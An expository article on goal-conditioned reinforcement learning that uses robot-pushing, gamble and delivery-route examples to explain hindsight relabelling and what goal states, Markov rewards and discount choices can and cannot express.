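# What goal states cannot express in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning

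## How a goal-conditioned agent is given its task

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains one agent to reach whichever target a person names, where ordinary reinforcement learning would train a separate agent for each task. The person describes the desired end state, and the agent works out how to reach it. Liu, Zhu and Zhang's survey *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists targets given as coordinates, camera images and short instructions such as "go to blue torch". Most of the research uses robots, real or simulated, and game-like worlds.

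Many tasks amount to reaching a particular state. This is less obvious for others, such as pushing a block across a table without scratching the wood or keeping a room at twenty degrees all winter. Whether such tasks can be expressed as "reach this state", and what has to be added when they cannot, depends on how the agent receives its task.

### States, actions and rewards

Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018) released FetchPush in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*. In this simulated task, which has become a common benchmark, a robot arm has to push a block to a mark on a table. The arm's controller reads the *state* of the scene twenty-five times a second. The state includes the gripper's position and velocity and the block's position, rotation and velocity. After each reading, the controller issues an *action* of four numbers. Three steer the gripper, and the fourth controls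 its fingers, which stay locked in this task so that the arm has to push the block and cannot grasp it. The simulator then computes the next state, and the cycle repeats until the *episode*, a single attempt at the task, ends after fifty steps. The *policy*, written π, is the rule that picks an action in each state.

Somebody has to settle what counts as doing well, and in ordinary reinforcement learning that is the job of the *reward function*. It assigns a number to every transition, meaning a state, the action that the agent takes there and the state that follows. If the number depends on that one transition and on nothing earlier, the reward function is *Markov*. The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

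return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) sets the discount factor γ to 0.98, so a reward fifty steps away weighs about 36% as much as an immediate one. The agent is trained to maximize expected return, and policies are ranked only by that measure. Anything the person wanted that the rewards do not reflect therefore has no effect on which policy is best.

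The simplest reward for the block is 1 for every step that leaves it at the mark and 0 for every other step. Plappert and colleagues use 0 and −1 instead. The two conventions differ by 1 at each step, so they rank policies identically as long as all episodes have the same length.

### Making the goal an input

A policy trained to reach one fixed target is of little use when the target moves, so a goal-conditioned policy takes the target as a second input. It is written π(a|s, g), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s when its goal is g. The goal comes from a *goal space* G. In FetchPush, G consists of positions, each with three coordinates.

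A state is a much bigger object than a goal, since it also contains the gripper, the velocities and the block's rotation. To compare the two, the designer supplies an *achieved-goal mapping* φ, a function that takes a state and returns the goal which that state achieves. For the pushing task φ throws away everything except the block's position. The reward then follows from a formula that Liu and colleagues give for the field at large:

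r(s, a, g) = 1 if ‖φ(s′) − g‖ ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise.

Here s′ is the state after the action and ε is a tolerance, 5 cm in FetchPush. The condition on the left of the comma is the *goal test*, and the states that pass it form the *goal set*. Training maximises the expected return averaged over many goals drawn at random from some range.

The tolerance is needed because a block on a continuous surface has zero probability of stopping at exactly g, as Salt and Gallagher (2025) point out in *Probabilistic Curriculum Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They also give an example of a simple φ that discards information. A robot's position is (x, y, z), but the task concerns only x and z, so φ(x, y, z) = (x, z) and y does not affect whether the test is passed.

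Goal sets tend to be very large for this reason. The FetchPush set contains every state with the block close enough to the target, regardless of where the gripper is or which way up the block lies. Plappert and colleagues report that the trained arm usually mixes pushing with rolling. Rolling is harmless for a solid cube, but it could spill an open box of screws, so a user who wanted to move one would need a different test.

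### Learning from a push that missed

An untrained arm almost never earns the reward. The block stays where it is or slides to the wrong place, and every step scores −1. Failed episodes therefore have the same return, so the learning algorithm has no basis for favoring one over another. Andrychowicz and colleagues show how quickly this prevents learning with a toy problem in which each action flips one bit of a string and the goal is a particular string. A standard algorithm, the Deep Q-Network (DQN), solved it for strings of up to 13 bits. When they added their remedy, *hindsight experience replay* (HER), DQN easily solved it for up to 50 bits, where there are about 10¹⁵ possible strings.

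HER treats a push that misses the mark as a successful push to wherever the block stopped. Suppose the block starts at (0, 0), in centimetres on the tabletop, and the mark is at (20, 0). The arm hits the block off-centre and sends it to (12, 9). That is 12 cm from the mark, well outside the tolerance, so every step of the episode counts as a failure.

After the episode the program picks a goal that the arm did achieve. The simplest choice is the one belonging to the final state, g′ = φ(s_T) = (12, 9). It then repeats the goal test on every recorded transition, with g′ in place of the mark:

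| Step | Block after the action | Reward with the mark (20, 0) as goal | Reward with (12, 9) as goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 2) | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | (8, 5) | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | (11, 8) | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | (12, 9) | −1 | 0 |

Both versions go into the *replay buffer*, a store of past transitions, which held a million in the original experiments. Swapping goals this way is called *hindsight relabelling*.

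The agent learns from random batches of transitions drawn from the buffer. For the arm, Andrychowicz and colleagues used Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients (DDPG), which trains two neural networks, a critic and a policy. The critic estimates Q(s, a, g), the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy towards g. For each transition in the batch, training moves this estimate towards r + γQ(s′, a′, g), where r and g are the reward and goal in the buffer and a′ is the action that the policy would pick next. The policy is trained to choose actions to which the critic gives high values. In the example, the reward of 0 at step 3 raises the critic's estimate for that push under the goal (12, 9). Later updates raise the estimates for step 2 and then step 1. Because both networks take the goal as an input, what they learn about (12, 9) generalises to nearby goals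 and, with enough episodes, to the mark.

The method needs an *off-policy* algorithm, one that can learn from actions which some other policy chose. The arm was aiming at (20, 0) when it acted, and a policy aiming at (12, 9) might have done something else. Reusing the data is legitimate because the goal affects the choice of action and leaves the physics alone: once the gripper strikes it, the block slides the same way whatever the arm was trying to do. (Relabelling can still introduce a bias when chance decides where the block ends up.)

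Andrychowicz and colleagues got better results by replaying each transition with four or eight states drawn at random from later in the same episode than by using the final state as the substitute goal. With relabelling, DDPG succeeded almost every time at pushing, at sliding a puck to a spot beyond the arm's reach, and at picking up a box, whereas it solved none of these tasks without relabelling. They also ran the pick-up policy on a physical robot, where it succeeded in two of five trials. After they retrained it with some noise in the observations, it succeeded in five of five, which is encouraging but a small sample.

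### What the method takes for granted

HER depends on two assumptions. The program must know φ to identify the goal that a failed push achieved. It must also be able to compute the reward for any goal on any stored transition. Plappert and colleagues call this second condition "a necessary requirement" and built their software around it. Every observation includes both the achieved goal and the desired one, and a separate function returns the reward for any pair. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, describe the condition as "oracle access" to the reward function. A simulator provides this access without extra work, but a person who watches the arm and presses a button after each good push does not, because there is no record of how that person would have judged the same push if the goal had been (12, 9).

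A stored transition contains two neighbouring states, so a goal test that depends on earlier events can't be evaluated from it. The usual solution is *state augmentation*, which adds memory to the state. Suppose the block must pass over a barcode scanner set into the table before it reaches the mark. A designer can add a bit, b, which starts at 0 and switches permanently to 1 when the block crosses the scanner. The state is now (s, b), which records whether the block has crossed. If φ returns the bit along with the position, "at the mark, with b = 1" is an ordinary goal, and relabelling works as before. The same method works for longer memories. In one of their experiments, Salt and Gallagher count a motor's target speed as reached only after the motor has held it for ten steps, which can be tested with a counter in the state but not from a single reading. The software of Plappert and colleagues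 has a slot for extra facts of this kind, but a fact stored only there is used to recompute the reward and isn't passed to the policy. In each case, someone had to know beforehand which event to record.

### The part that people still write

Andrychowicz and colleagues present HER as a way to avoid "the need for complicated reward engineering". They contrast it with an earlier project on stacking one brick on another, whose designers had to balance five terms in a cost function. They also tried rewarding the arm for bringing the block closer to the target. With the distance-based rewards they tried, the arm learned none of the three tasks, with or without relabelling. In some runs it learned not to touch the block at all, because pushing it the wrong way reduced its reward. A year later, Plappert and colleagues found that HER could learn from distance-based rewards, though it still did best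 with a simple success-or-failure reward. Together, these results suggest that relabelling spares people the work of designing rewards that guide the agent towards the goal, and that crude versions of such rewards often work worse than rewarding success alone.

A person still has to design the reward function, by choosing φ, the tolerance, the distance measure and the range of training goals in the formula above. Choosing φ is a hard problem, but even the tolerance requires judgement. In their evaluation, Andrychowicz and colleagues counted a push as successful if the block finished within 7 cm of the target, and allowed 20 cm for sliding. FetchPush allows 5 cm for pushing, so a block that stops 6 cm away passes the first test but fails the second. The physical setup doesn't determine which threshold is correct. The same suite of tasks includes a robotic hand that must turn a pen to a given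 orientation, and the goal test ignores how far the pen has rotated about its own length. This is sensible for most pens, but it is still the designers' decision about what matters, and it applies to every goal the agent receives.

So each task no longer needs its own reward function. One template covers every position on the table, which saves a lot of work, but any mistake in the template applies to every position.

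### From 1993 to the present

The problem is older than deep learning. Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, introduced an algorithm for goals that change while the agent is at work, as they would for a delivery robot. According to Kaelbling's companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, the algorithm keeps a table of the expected number of steps from each situation, after each possible action, to each goal, and picks the action with the smallest number for the current goal. It has no reward function. Whenever the agent moves, the algorithm can update the entries for every goal, whichever one the agent was pursuing, because the observed move is equally informative about all of them. This is essentially relabelling, and Kaelbling reports that the algorithm needed about a tenth of the data that conventional methods did.

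A table with an entry for every pair of situations soon becomes too big. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) replaced it with a single function V(s, g), which can be represented by a neural network and estimates the value of any state for any goal, including goals that never came up in training. They set aside the "thorny issue" of where goals come from and how to represent them, and mostly used states as goals. HER adopted this design and added the relabelling.

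Relabelling is still common. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GCHR*, keep HER's substitute goals and add two terms to the training objective. One draws the policy towards actions that have led to those goals before, and the other towards the actions it would take if it were heading for any place it has already visited. Matthews and colleagues call HER "ubiquitous" for tasks with a success-or-failure reward, but return to something close to the 1993 scheme. Their network outputs values for every goal together, so each transition updates all 512 goals in their version of Craftax, a survival game. This slows training by only 34% compared with learning one goal at a time, whereas relabelling each transition 512 times would be 264 times slower than their method. The game generates a new world for every episode, so the agent never sees the same observation twice, and a goal of returning to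 an exact state would be meaningless. The goals are instead conditions that people wrote, such as owning a stone pickaxe, and one state can satisfy several of them.

### Two pushes with one label

Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, take hindsight further. They drop the critic and train the policy only to imitate its own past episodes, reasoning that "any trajectory is a successful demonstration for reaching the final state". Their objective counts only whether the agent is at the goal on the last step, so a trajectory that missed its original goal still counts as optimal for reaching the state where it ended, whatever route it took.

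Two pushes can both bring the block to (12, 9), at the same step and with the arm in the same pose. In one, the block slides straight across the table. In the other, the arm pushes it along the table's edge, with a third of the block hanging over, before bringing it back in. Because the final state is the same, both episodes receive the label (12, 9) and the same return, and an imitating agent will copy either. The table's owner would care a good deal about the difference, but cannot express that by specifying where the block should end up.

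Researchers in AI planning met the same difficulty before neural networks became dominant in the field. Doyle argued that goals as planners conceived them are "deficient as the sole expression of an agent's objectives", while acknowledging that they have computational advantages over numerical utilities. Two trajectories that end in the same state receive the same label. How much of what people want from an agent can an end state express, with or without added memory, and what can it never express?

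## Which rankings of behaviour a goal state can produce

Whether an end state can express what somebody wants depends on what "express" means. The weakest requirement is that the wanted behaviour be optimal. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) call an objective correct if some optimal solution produces the wanted *trace*, the sequence of states and actions that an agent goes through. They call it *underspecified* if other traces are also optimal, because the agent may then pick one that nobody had in mind.

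*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) sets three stricter tests. In the first, a person sorts all policies into acceptable and unacceptable, and the objective has to score every acceptable policy strictly above every unacceptable one. In the second, the person ranks the policies, and the objective has to reproduce that *policy ordering*. The third is the same as the second, but with trajectories instead of policies.

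An agent follows bad policies for most of its training, so how they are ranked matters. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) defines expressivity by policy orderings largely because training often fails to find the best policy. Abel and colleagues give the example of a small grid with a fire in one square and a goal in another. If the task is to reach the goal as quickly as possible, an agent that walks straight into the fire does no worse than one that never leaves the start.

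A goal set defines a Markov reward that equals 1 in the goal states and 0 everywhere else. Markov rewards can therefore express anything that goal sets can, whichever test one applies, but the reverse isn't true. A world with ten states has 1,024 possible goal sets, which produce at most 1,024 policy orderings for a given discount factor, whereas a reward function can assign any number to any state.

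The reward for a goal has to be all or nothing. Rani and colleagues convert planning goals, which are lists of facts that must be true at the end, by giving a fixed reward for each listed fact that is true when the agent chooses to exit. An agent that exits with one of two facts true therefore receives half the full reward. Suppose each fact is worth 1, the second would take ten more steps to make true, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Waiting for both is then worth 2 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.70, while exiting now is worth 1, so the agent exits with only one fact true.

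### A detour that no goal makes optimal

Suppose one push can take the block from A to D, but the block's owner wants it to travel A → B → C → D so that a camera at B can photograph it. Both routes end in D, so they meet the same goals. If the shortest plan counts as best, as in simple planning problems, the three-push route ranks below the direct route whatever the goal is.

Rani and colleagues prove the general version for deterministic worlds. If a trace contains two states more than two positions apart, and a single action leads from the earlier state to the later one, cutting out the steps between them gives a shorter trace with the same last state. The shorter trace meets every goal that the long one meets, and meets it sooner, so the long trace is not optimal for any goal. Conversely, a trace that is a shortest route to its last state is optimal for the goal of being in exactly that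 state. Under this convention, therefore, only shortest routes can be optimal for a goal.

Rewards can do better, although the proof that Rani and colleagues give for them is rather cheap. They set every reward to zero. All policies then tie, the detour is among the optimal ones, and the definition is met. But so is doing nothing, which makes the objective underspecified by their own account. A stronger construction pays for each step of the wanted trace and punishes everything else:

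r(s, a) = 1 if the trace takes action a in state s; 0 for stopping in its last state; −L for anything else.

An agent that receives at most 1 per step can receive at most 1/(1 − γ) in total, so if L is set to that amount, leaving the trace loses more reward than the agent can later make up. With γ at 0.98, L is 50, and the detour becomes the only optimal trace. The trace must not visit a state twice, because a policy that sees only the current state may need to act differently on the second visit. Each pair of state and action must also have its own reward, which the rewards in *Goals vs. Rewards* do not always allow because they are sums over individual facts.

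A reward function can therefore produce the ranking that a goal state cannot, but the owner has to write down the route. This is easy for three pushes. For an episode of fifty steps, the reward function amounts to a recording of the behaviour, and much of the convenience of stating a goal is lost.

### What happens when goals are added up

Rewards and goals are nevertheless close relatives. Any reward that depends only on the state is a weighted sum of goal rewards, with one term for each state g:

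r(s) = Σ r(g) · 1[s = g]

The bracket equals 1 when s is g and 0 otherwise. Expected returns add up in the same way. For a fixed policy π,

V^π(r) = Σ r(g) · V^π(g)

where V^π(g) is the expected return that π would earn if g were its only goal. It is tempting to conclude that an agent which has mastered every goal has thereby mastered every reward. That doesn't follow, because the second equation holds for one policy at a time, and the best policy changes with the goal.

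A choice between three gambles shows this. The agent acts once. Action b reaches state B with probability 0.6, action c reaches state C with probability 0.6, and action m reaches B or C with probability 0.5 each. If b or c fails, the agent ends up in state F. Let B be worth 1 and C worth 0.9.

| Action | Chance of B | Chance of C | Chance of F | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
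| c | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.54 |
| m | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.95 |

Under the reward, m is easily the best choice, but b is best for goal B and c is best for goal C. An agent that learned only the best policy for each goal would therefore never learn to choose m.

The goal set {B, C} makes m optimal, since m always lands in B or C, but it scores b and c equally at 0.6, while the reward puts b ahead of c. None of the eight goal sets that can be formed from B, C and F gives the order m, b, c. With more actions, goal sets can fail to identify even the best action. Suppose there is also an action d that reaches B with probability 0.57 and C with probability 0.25, and that C is worth only 0.2. The values are then 0.60 for b, 0.12 for c, 0.60 for m and 0.62 for d. So d is the best action, but it is best for no goal set except the empty set and the set of everything, which score all actions equally. Compared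 with b, d gives up a little of the chance of reaching B for some chance of reaching C, and to prefer it a person needs a way to record that C is worth a fifth of B.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, draw the same lesson from a rat in a room with three pieces of cheese. One goal is to get the big piece and a small blue one, and the other is to get the big piece and a small pink one. The best path for each goal curves past its small piece. Averaging the two paths sends the rat straight to the big piece, so it misses both small ones. Combining the goals before planning gives a path that collects all three. Abel and Ho's table of goal languages also gives the logical goals of classical planning the same expressivity as Markov reward, which seems to overstate what logical goals can express, given the detour and the gambles.

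### One model for many rewards

The addition of values is still useful, and a family of methods relies on it to train an agent before anybody has chosen the reward. What these methods learn is the *successor measure*, which *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) writes as a discounted count of visits:

M^π(s, a, g) = expected value of 1[s₀ = g] + γ · 1[s₁ = g] + γ² · 1[s₂ = g] + …

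Suppose the agent starts in s, takes action a and then follows π. The count of steps spent in a state g is the value of π when g is the only goal and every step there is rewarded. Multiplying each state's count by its reward and adding the products gives the value of π under any reward function, with no further experience of the environment.

Knowing the value of one policy doesn't produce the best policy for a new reward, as the gambles show. *Forward-backward* methods deal with this by training a whole family of policies π_z, each labelled by a list of numbers z. A network F describes where the agent will go from a given state and action under π_z, and a network B describes each state as a destination. Training makes their product match the successor measure:

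F(s, a, z) · B(g) ≈ M^{π_z}(s, a, g) / ρ(g)

where ρ(g) is the frequency of g in some reference distribution, such as the training data. When a reward arrives, the program averages B(g) over that distribution, weighting each state by its reward. The result, z_r, is the label of the policy to use. Substituting the product into the weighted sum shows why this works: the value of taking action a comes out as F(s, a, z_r) · z_r, and the agent picks the action for which that number is largest. In the example, a reward of 1 for B and 0.9 for C has its own label, and the policy trained under that label can learn to choose m. Nothing has to be assembled from the policies for B and for C.

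*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that in theory the method can represent any reward function. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) show in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact version needs F and B to have at least as many dimensions as the world has state-action pairs, which means infinitely many for a robot arm with continuous joints. With fewer dimensions, there are always some rewards for which the predicted values can be wrong by any amount. The remaining guarantee, as *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states it, covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the features in B, and only if the factorisation is exact.

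F is also hard to learn in practice, because it depends on the policies and the policies depend on it. Zheng and colleagues found that, in a world of three states, the networks had still not converged on the right answer after 100,000 training steps. Their alternative learns the successor measure of one fixed policy, the one that gathered the data, and then improves on that policy once for whatever reward is given. On average over ten groups of tasks, this scored about 1.4 times as high as the original method. The score rose from 246 to 645 for a simulated four-legged robot but fell from 400 to 379 for a two-legged walker. They acknowledge that a single improvement may also fall short of the best policy.

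On several goal-reaching tasks, Zheng and colleagues' method did worse than methods that explicitly learn distances to goals. They suspect this is because a reward for a single goal state leaves their method with only one of B's descriptions to work from. Such a reward may therefore be one of the harder ones for a general-purpose model to use, even though it is the simplest for a person to write.

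### What Markov rewards cannot express either

In every case so far where goals failed, rewards have worked. The *reward hypothesis* is a well-known conjecture in reinforcement learning that all goals and purposes amount to maximising an expected sum of rewards. Abel and colleagues tested it for Markov rewards and found that each of their three kinds of task includes cases that no Markov reward can express.

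One of their counterexamples has the structure of a sorting job. Suppose a robot's camera shows only the part in its gripper, which is a screw or a bolt, and the robot drops each part into a left or a right tray. The owner wants the two kinds kept apart but doesn't mind which goes where, so putting screws left and bolts right is acceptable, and so is the reverse. A Markov reward here consists of four values, one for each kind of part in each tray. Each sorting policy uses two of these values, and together the two policies use all four. The same is true of the two policies that put everything in one tray. The two pairs therefore earn the same total reward, so the sorting policies can't both earn more than both one-tray policies. Abel and colleagues mention a similar task on a grid, "always move the same direction". Always going north is acceptable, and so is always going east, but no reward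 on position and action favours all the consistent policies over all the mixed ones.

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm for determining whether a suitable reward exists. A policy's value is the sum of its expected visits multiplied by the rewards, so requiring one policy to beat another gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. The algorithm writes down these inequalities for the acceptable policies and every policy that differs from one of them in a single action. A standard solver then finds a reward or shows that there is none, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If the reward may take only finitely many values, a version of the problem becomes NP-hard, which means that no efficient algorithm is known and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Abel and colleagues don't discuss goal sets here, but a goal set is a reward with two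 values, so choosing the right goal may well be computationally harder than choosing the right reward.

Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried, using small random worlds that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward, and the share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. But a world with one state and two actions has no inexpressible sets, since a reward can favour either action or make them equal. Abel and Ho state in an informal summary of the theorem that every finite environment contains an inexpressible set, but the original proof shows only that some environments do.

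The sorting robot fails because its state doesn't record where earlier parts went. If the state recorded which tray received the first screw, a Markov reward function could reward each part placed in the matching tray. If the state included the contents of both trays, "no tray contains both kinds" could even serve as a goal test, at least after all the parts had been put away.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) identifies exactly when a reward fails to express preferences only because it lacks memory. It starts with preferences between *prospects*, which are probability distributions over whole histories, and uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions for rational choice. The preferences must cover every pair of prospects (completeness) and contain no cycles (transitivity). Mixing two prospects with the same third one must not change their order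 (independence). When one prospect lies between two others, some lottery over those two must be exactly as good as it (continuity). Preferences that meet all four conditions can be represented by a number u(h) for each history h, and the reward for a step can then be the change in u over that step. This reward may depend on the whole history so far.

To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*. It holds exactly when u can be built up one step at a time:

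u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

Here t is a single step and γ(t) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that, unlike the usual constant γ, may differ from step to step. The equation means that an earlier step can shrink the difference between two continuations but can't create or reverse one. Suppose that reaching the mark is worth something only after a scan by the barcode scanner set into the table. Without a scan, "block at the mark" and "block elsewhere" are equally worthless. If a scan precedes both, the first is better. No factor γ(t) turns a difference of zero into a positive one, so a reward on positions alone can't represent the preference. The condition can hold again once the state contains the bit that records the scan. Bowling and colleagues trace the two-policy counterexample to this fifth condition too. Another of Abel and colleagues' cases concerns policies that differ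 only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude this case because they compare policies by the histories they produce.

Adding memory does not help if a ranking violates one of the first four conditions. Subramani and colleagues give the example of wanting something to happen with at least a certain probability and being indifferent to anything higher. Suppose a factory needs the arm to reach the mark at least half the time. An arm that succeeds in 60% of attempts is then as good as one that always succeeds. If each arm then has a separate 50% chance of a power cut, their success rates drop to 30% and 50%, and only the second is acceptable. This violates independence, because two equally good options should remain equally good when each is mixed with the same chance of the same bad outcome. Subramani and colleagues prove that some orderings of this kind cannot be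 expressed by any scheme that scores each trajectory and averages the scores, however much of the past the score takes into account. Rewards and goals with added memory are both schemes of this type. Bowling and colleagues show that limits on an expected cost can also violate independence and continuity.

Subramani and colleagues compared seventeen ways of stating objectives, not including plain goal states. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they asked whether one can produce every policy ordering that the other can. They suspect that none of the most expressive options is practical to optimise in general, so a richer way of stating objectives may not remove all these limits in practice. Many of the less expressive options can't be ranked against each other, because each can express orderings that the other can't. For example, temporal logic can express some orderings that Markov rewards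 can't, because the value a Markov reward assigns to a policy changes gradually as the policy does, while the value assigned by a logical formula can change abruptly.

The same logic is weaker than Markov reward in another respect. A formula is either true or false of a trajectory, so when the environment and the policies are deterministic, every policy scores 1 or 0 and there are at most two ranks. A goal test applied once, at the end of an episode, has the same limit. Discounting allows more ranks, but they reflect only how long each policy took to reach the goal. If three policies reach it after 3, 5 and 8 steps, the episode stops there, and γ is 0.98, their returns are about 0.96, 0.92 and 0.87.

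## Speed, reliability and staying at the goal

When every policy is certain to reach the goal, it seems natural to prefer the fastest one. When outcomes are uncertain, an agent may have to choose between a faster policy and a more reliable one, and a goal state does not specify how much reliability to give up for speed. The discount factor, the episode length and the rule for ending an episode determine that tradeoff, though they look like technical details.

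Suppose a delivery robot can reach a loading bay by two routes. The short one takes 5 steps and crosses a wet ramp, where the robot has a 10% chance of sliding into a ditch permanently. The long one takes 20 steps and always succeeds. Let T be the number of steps until the robot first reaches the bay, and count γ^T as 0 if it never does. Three common criteria are the probability of ever reaching the goal, the expected discounted success E[γ^T], and the expected number of steps.

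| Criterion | Short route | Long route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of ever reaching the goal | 0.9 | 1 | Long |
| E[γ^T] with γ = 0.99 | 0.856 | 0.818 | Short |
| E[γ^T] with γ = 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.980 | Long |
| Expected steps, no time limit | Infinite | 20 | Long |
| Expected steps, episodes of 50 steps | 9.5 | 20 | Short |

The goal is the same in every row. Under E[γ^T], the routes tie when 0.9γ⁵ = γ²⁰, or γ ≈ 0.993. With γ = 0.98, as in the original HER experiments, the robot should take the ramp as long as it gets across more than about 74% of the time. A designer who chose 0.98 because it made training stable may never have considered the risk of the robot ending up in a ditch.

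### Discounts and deadlines

The discount can be understood as a probability of 1 − γ that the robot is switched off after each step. Then γ^T is the probability that the robot is still running after T steps, and E[γ^T] is the probability that it arrives before being switched off. At γ = 0.99, the switch-off ends 18% of trips by the long route but only 5% of trips by the short one, and this difference outweighs the risk on the ramp.

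*Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three versions of goal reaching that researchers often treat as interchangeable. The *persistent goal* version gives the agent a discounted reward at every visit to the goal. The *exact timing* version rewards it only for being at the goal at step K. The *opportunity window* version rewards its first arrival, if that comes within K steps. The paper proves that the three can have different optimal policies in the same environment, and gives the example of an agent that can either jump a river, with an 8% chance of success, or walk round by a bridge. The delivery robot has a similar choice. With a window of 10 steps, the short route scores 0.9 and the long route scores 0. With a window of 20 steps or more and no discount, the long route scores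 1 and the short route scores 0.9.

These differences shrink in deterministic environments. Modirshanechi and colleagues also prove that the persistent goal and the opportunity window share an optimal policy there, which is to take the shortest path. Some standard benchmarks are deterministic, so the choice is easy to overlook when using them.

The choice of objective matters more when training and testing use different versions. The simplest form of HER, which substitutes the final state for the goal, is closest to exact timing, while other algorithms rely on the mathematics of persistent goals. Ghosh and colleagues chose exact timing deliberately, noting that it gives the agent no reason to hurry and favours safe routes over short, risky ones. Exact timing also suits relabelling better than a minimum-time objective would, because an episode that wandered for fifty steps before reaching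 a state is a poor example of how to reach it quickly.

### What a failure costs

Counting steps fails as a measure of speed when the agent can get stuck. With no time limit, the short route's expected number of steps is infinite, so the long route wins. If the long route also failed once in a thousand trips, both expected values would be infinite and could not be used to rank the routes. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, call a state a *dead end* if no policy can reach the goal from it, and propose two ways to handle dead ends that the agent can't be sure of avoiding.

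One approach is to assign a finite penalty to failure. In their example, a fan can fly to a concert by private jet or, far more cheaply, on an airline with a connection that might not work out. Missing the concert wastes only the price of the ticket, so the airline is the sensible choice. The other approach is for cases such as climbing Everest, where no finite penalty seems right. The planner first maximises the probability of reaching the goal, and uses cost only to choose among plans that tie. It would therefore accept a detour of any length for the smallest gain in probability.

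A limit on episode length also sets the penalty for failure. In a 50-step episode, ending up in the ditch counts as 50 steps, so the short route averages 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 50 = 9.5 steps. The long route becomes better only when a failure counts as more than 155 steps. Anyone who chooses a 50-step limit to keep simulations short therefore also sets the penalty for losing the robot below that threshold.

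Even with an explicit penalty D for dead ends, a state that can still reach the goal may score worse than a dead end. Kolobov and colleagues describe a state whose only action has a small cost and almost always leads to a dead end. With D = 100, an action cost of 1.01 and a 1% chance of success, the expected cost is 1.01 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.01, which is more than the penalty for a dead end. Raising D doesn't help if the action cost rises with it. Kolobov and colleagues solve this by letting the agent give up and take the penalty whenever the expected cost of continuing is at least D.

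Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, studied the same problem for robots near staircases and steep slopes. They show that an undiscounted penalty for each action guarantees a plan that reaches the goal, provided such a plan exists. Discounting removes the guarantee, whether the agent is penalized for each action or rewarded at the goal. The two discounted schemes rank routes identically, because a penalty of 1 per step adds up over T steps to (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), which is smallest when γ^T is largest.

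Koenig and Liu interpret discounting as optimism in the face of uncertainty. For example, one route might always take 20 steps, while another takes either 1 or 39, each with probability one half. Both average 20 steps and always reach the goal, but at γ = 0.99 the first scores 0.818 and the second 0.833, because arriving 19 steps early raises the score more than arriving 19 steps late lowers it.

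The probability of ever reaching the goal can also be written as a return. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) does this with a cost of −1 for entering the terminal state and 0 for every other transition, equivalent to a single undiscounted reward on arrival. With this reward, the robot takes the long route, but a 2,000-step route with the same probability of reaching the goal would have the same expected return.

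### Touching the goal and staying there

Ending the episode on arrival makes sense for a maze but not for balancing a pole, where the point is to keep it upright. Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2025), in *A tale of two goals*, call the maze's goal terminal and the pole's non-terminal. The same goal test applies in both cases, but the wanted behaviour is different. (A task such as balancing a pole for ever, which no arrival completes, raises further problems.)

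A cart whose goal is a position on a track might satisfy the goal test for two steps if it passes through at full speed. With a reward of 1 per step at the goal and γ = 0.99, a cart that arrives at step 5 and passes through earns about 1.9, while one that arrives at step 20 and stays indefinitely earns 0.818/(1 − 0.99) ≈ 82. If the episode ends when the cart first reaches the goal, the faster cart earns more.

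Serris and colleagues observed the effect in a simulated cart that balanced a pole while moving through a series of positions. Reaching a position didn't end the episode. An agent that saw only its current goal slowed down before each one, because it had learned to stop there and collect a reward on every later step. It reached the last position, but took longer than agents that also saw the next goal and earned only one reward for each intermediate goal.

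In a second task, where reaching the goal did end the episode, the agent that saw one goal at a time made the opposite mistake. It drove a car that couldn't stop or make sharp turns, and it often reached a waypoint in a corridor at an angle from which it could no longer make the next turn. It reached 20% of the test goals, while the agents that also knew a later goal reached all of them.

Whether the distinction matters depends partly on which features of the state φ keeps. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that an agent rewarded for returning to a goal and one rewarded only for its first arrival can share an optimal policy if the window is unlimited. But their proof treats each goal as one complete state, including velocity. The cart's goal covers many states, some at rest and some moving fast, and the best one to arrive in depends on what happens next. Modirshanechi and colleagues acknowledge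 that practical goals often leave out velocity and that their framework would need to be extended to cover such goals.

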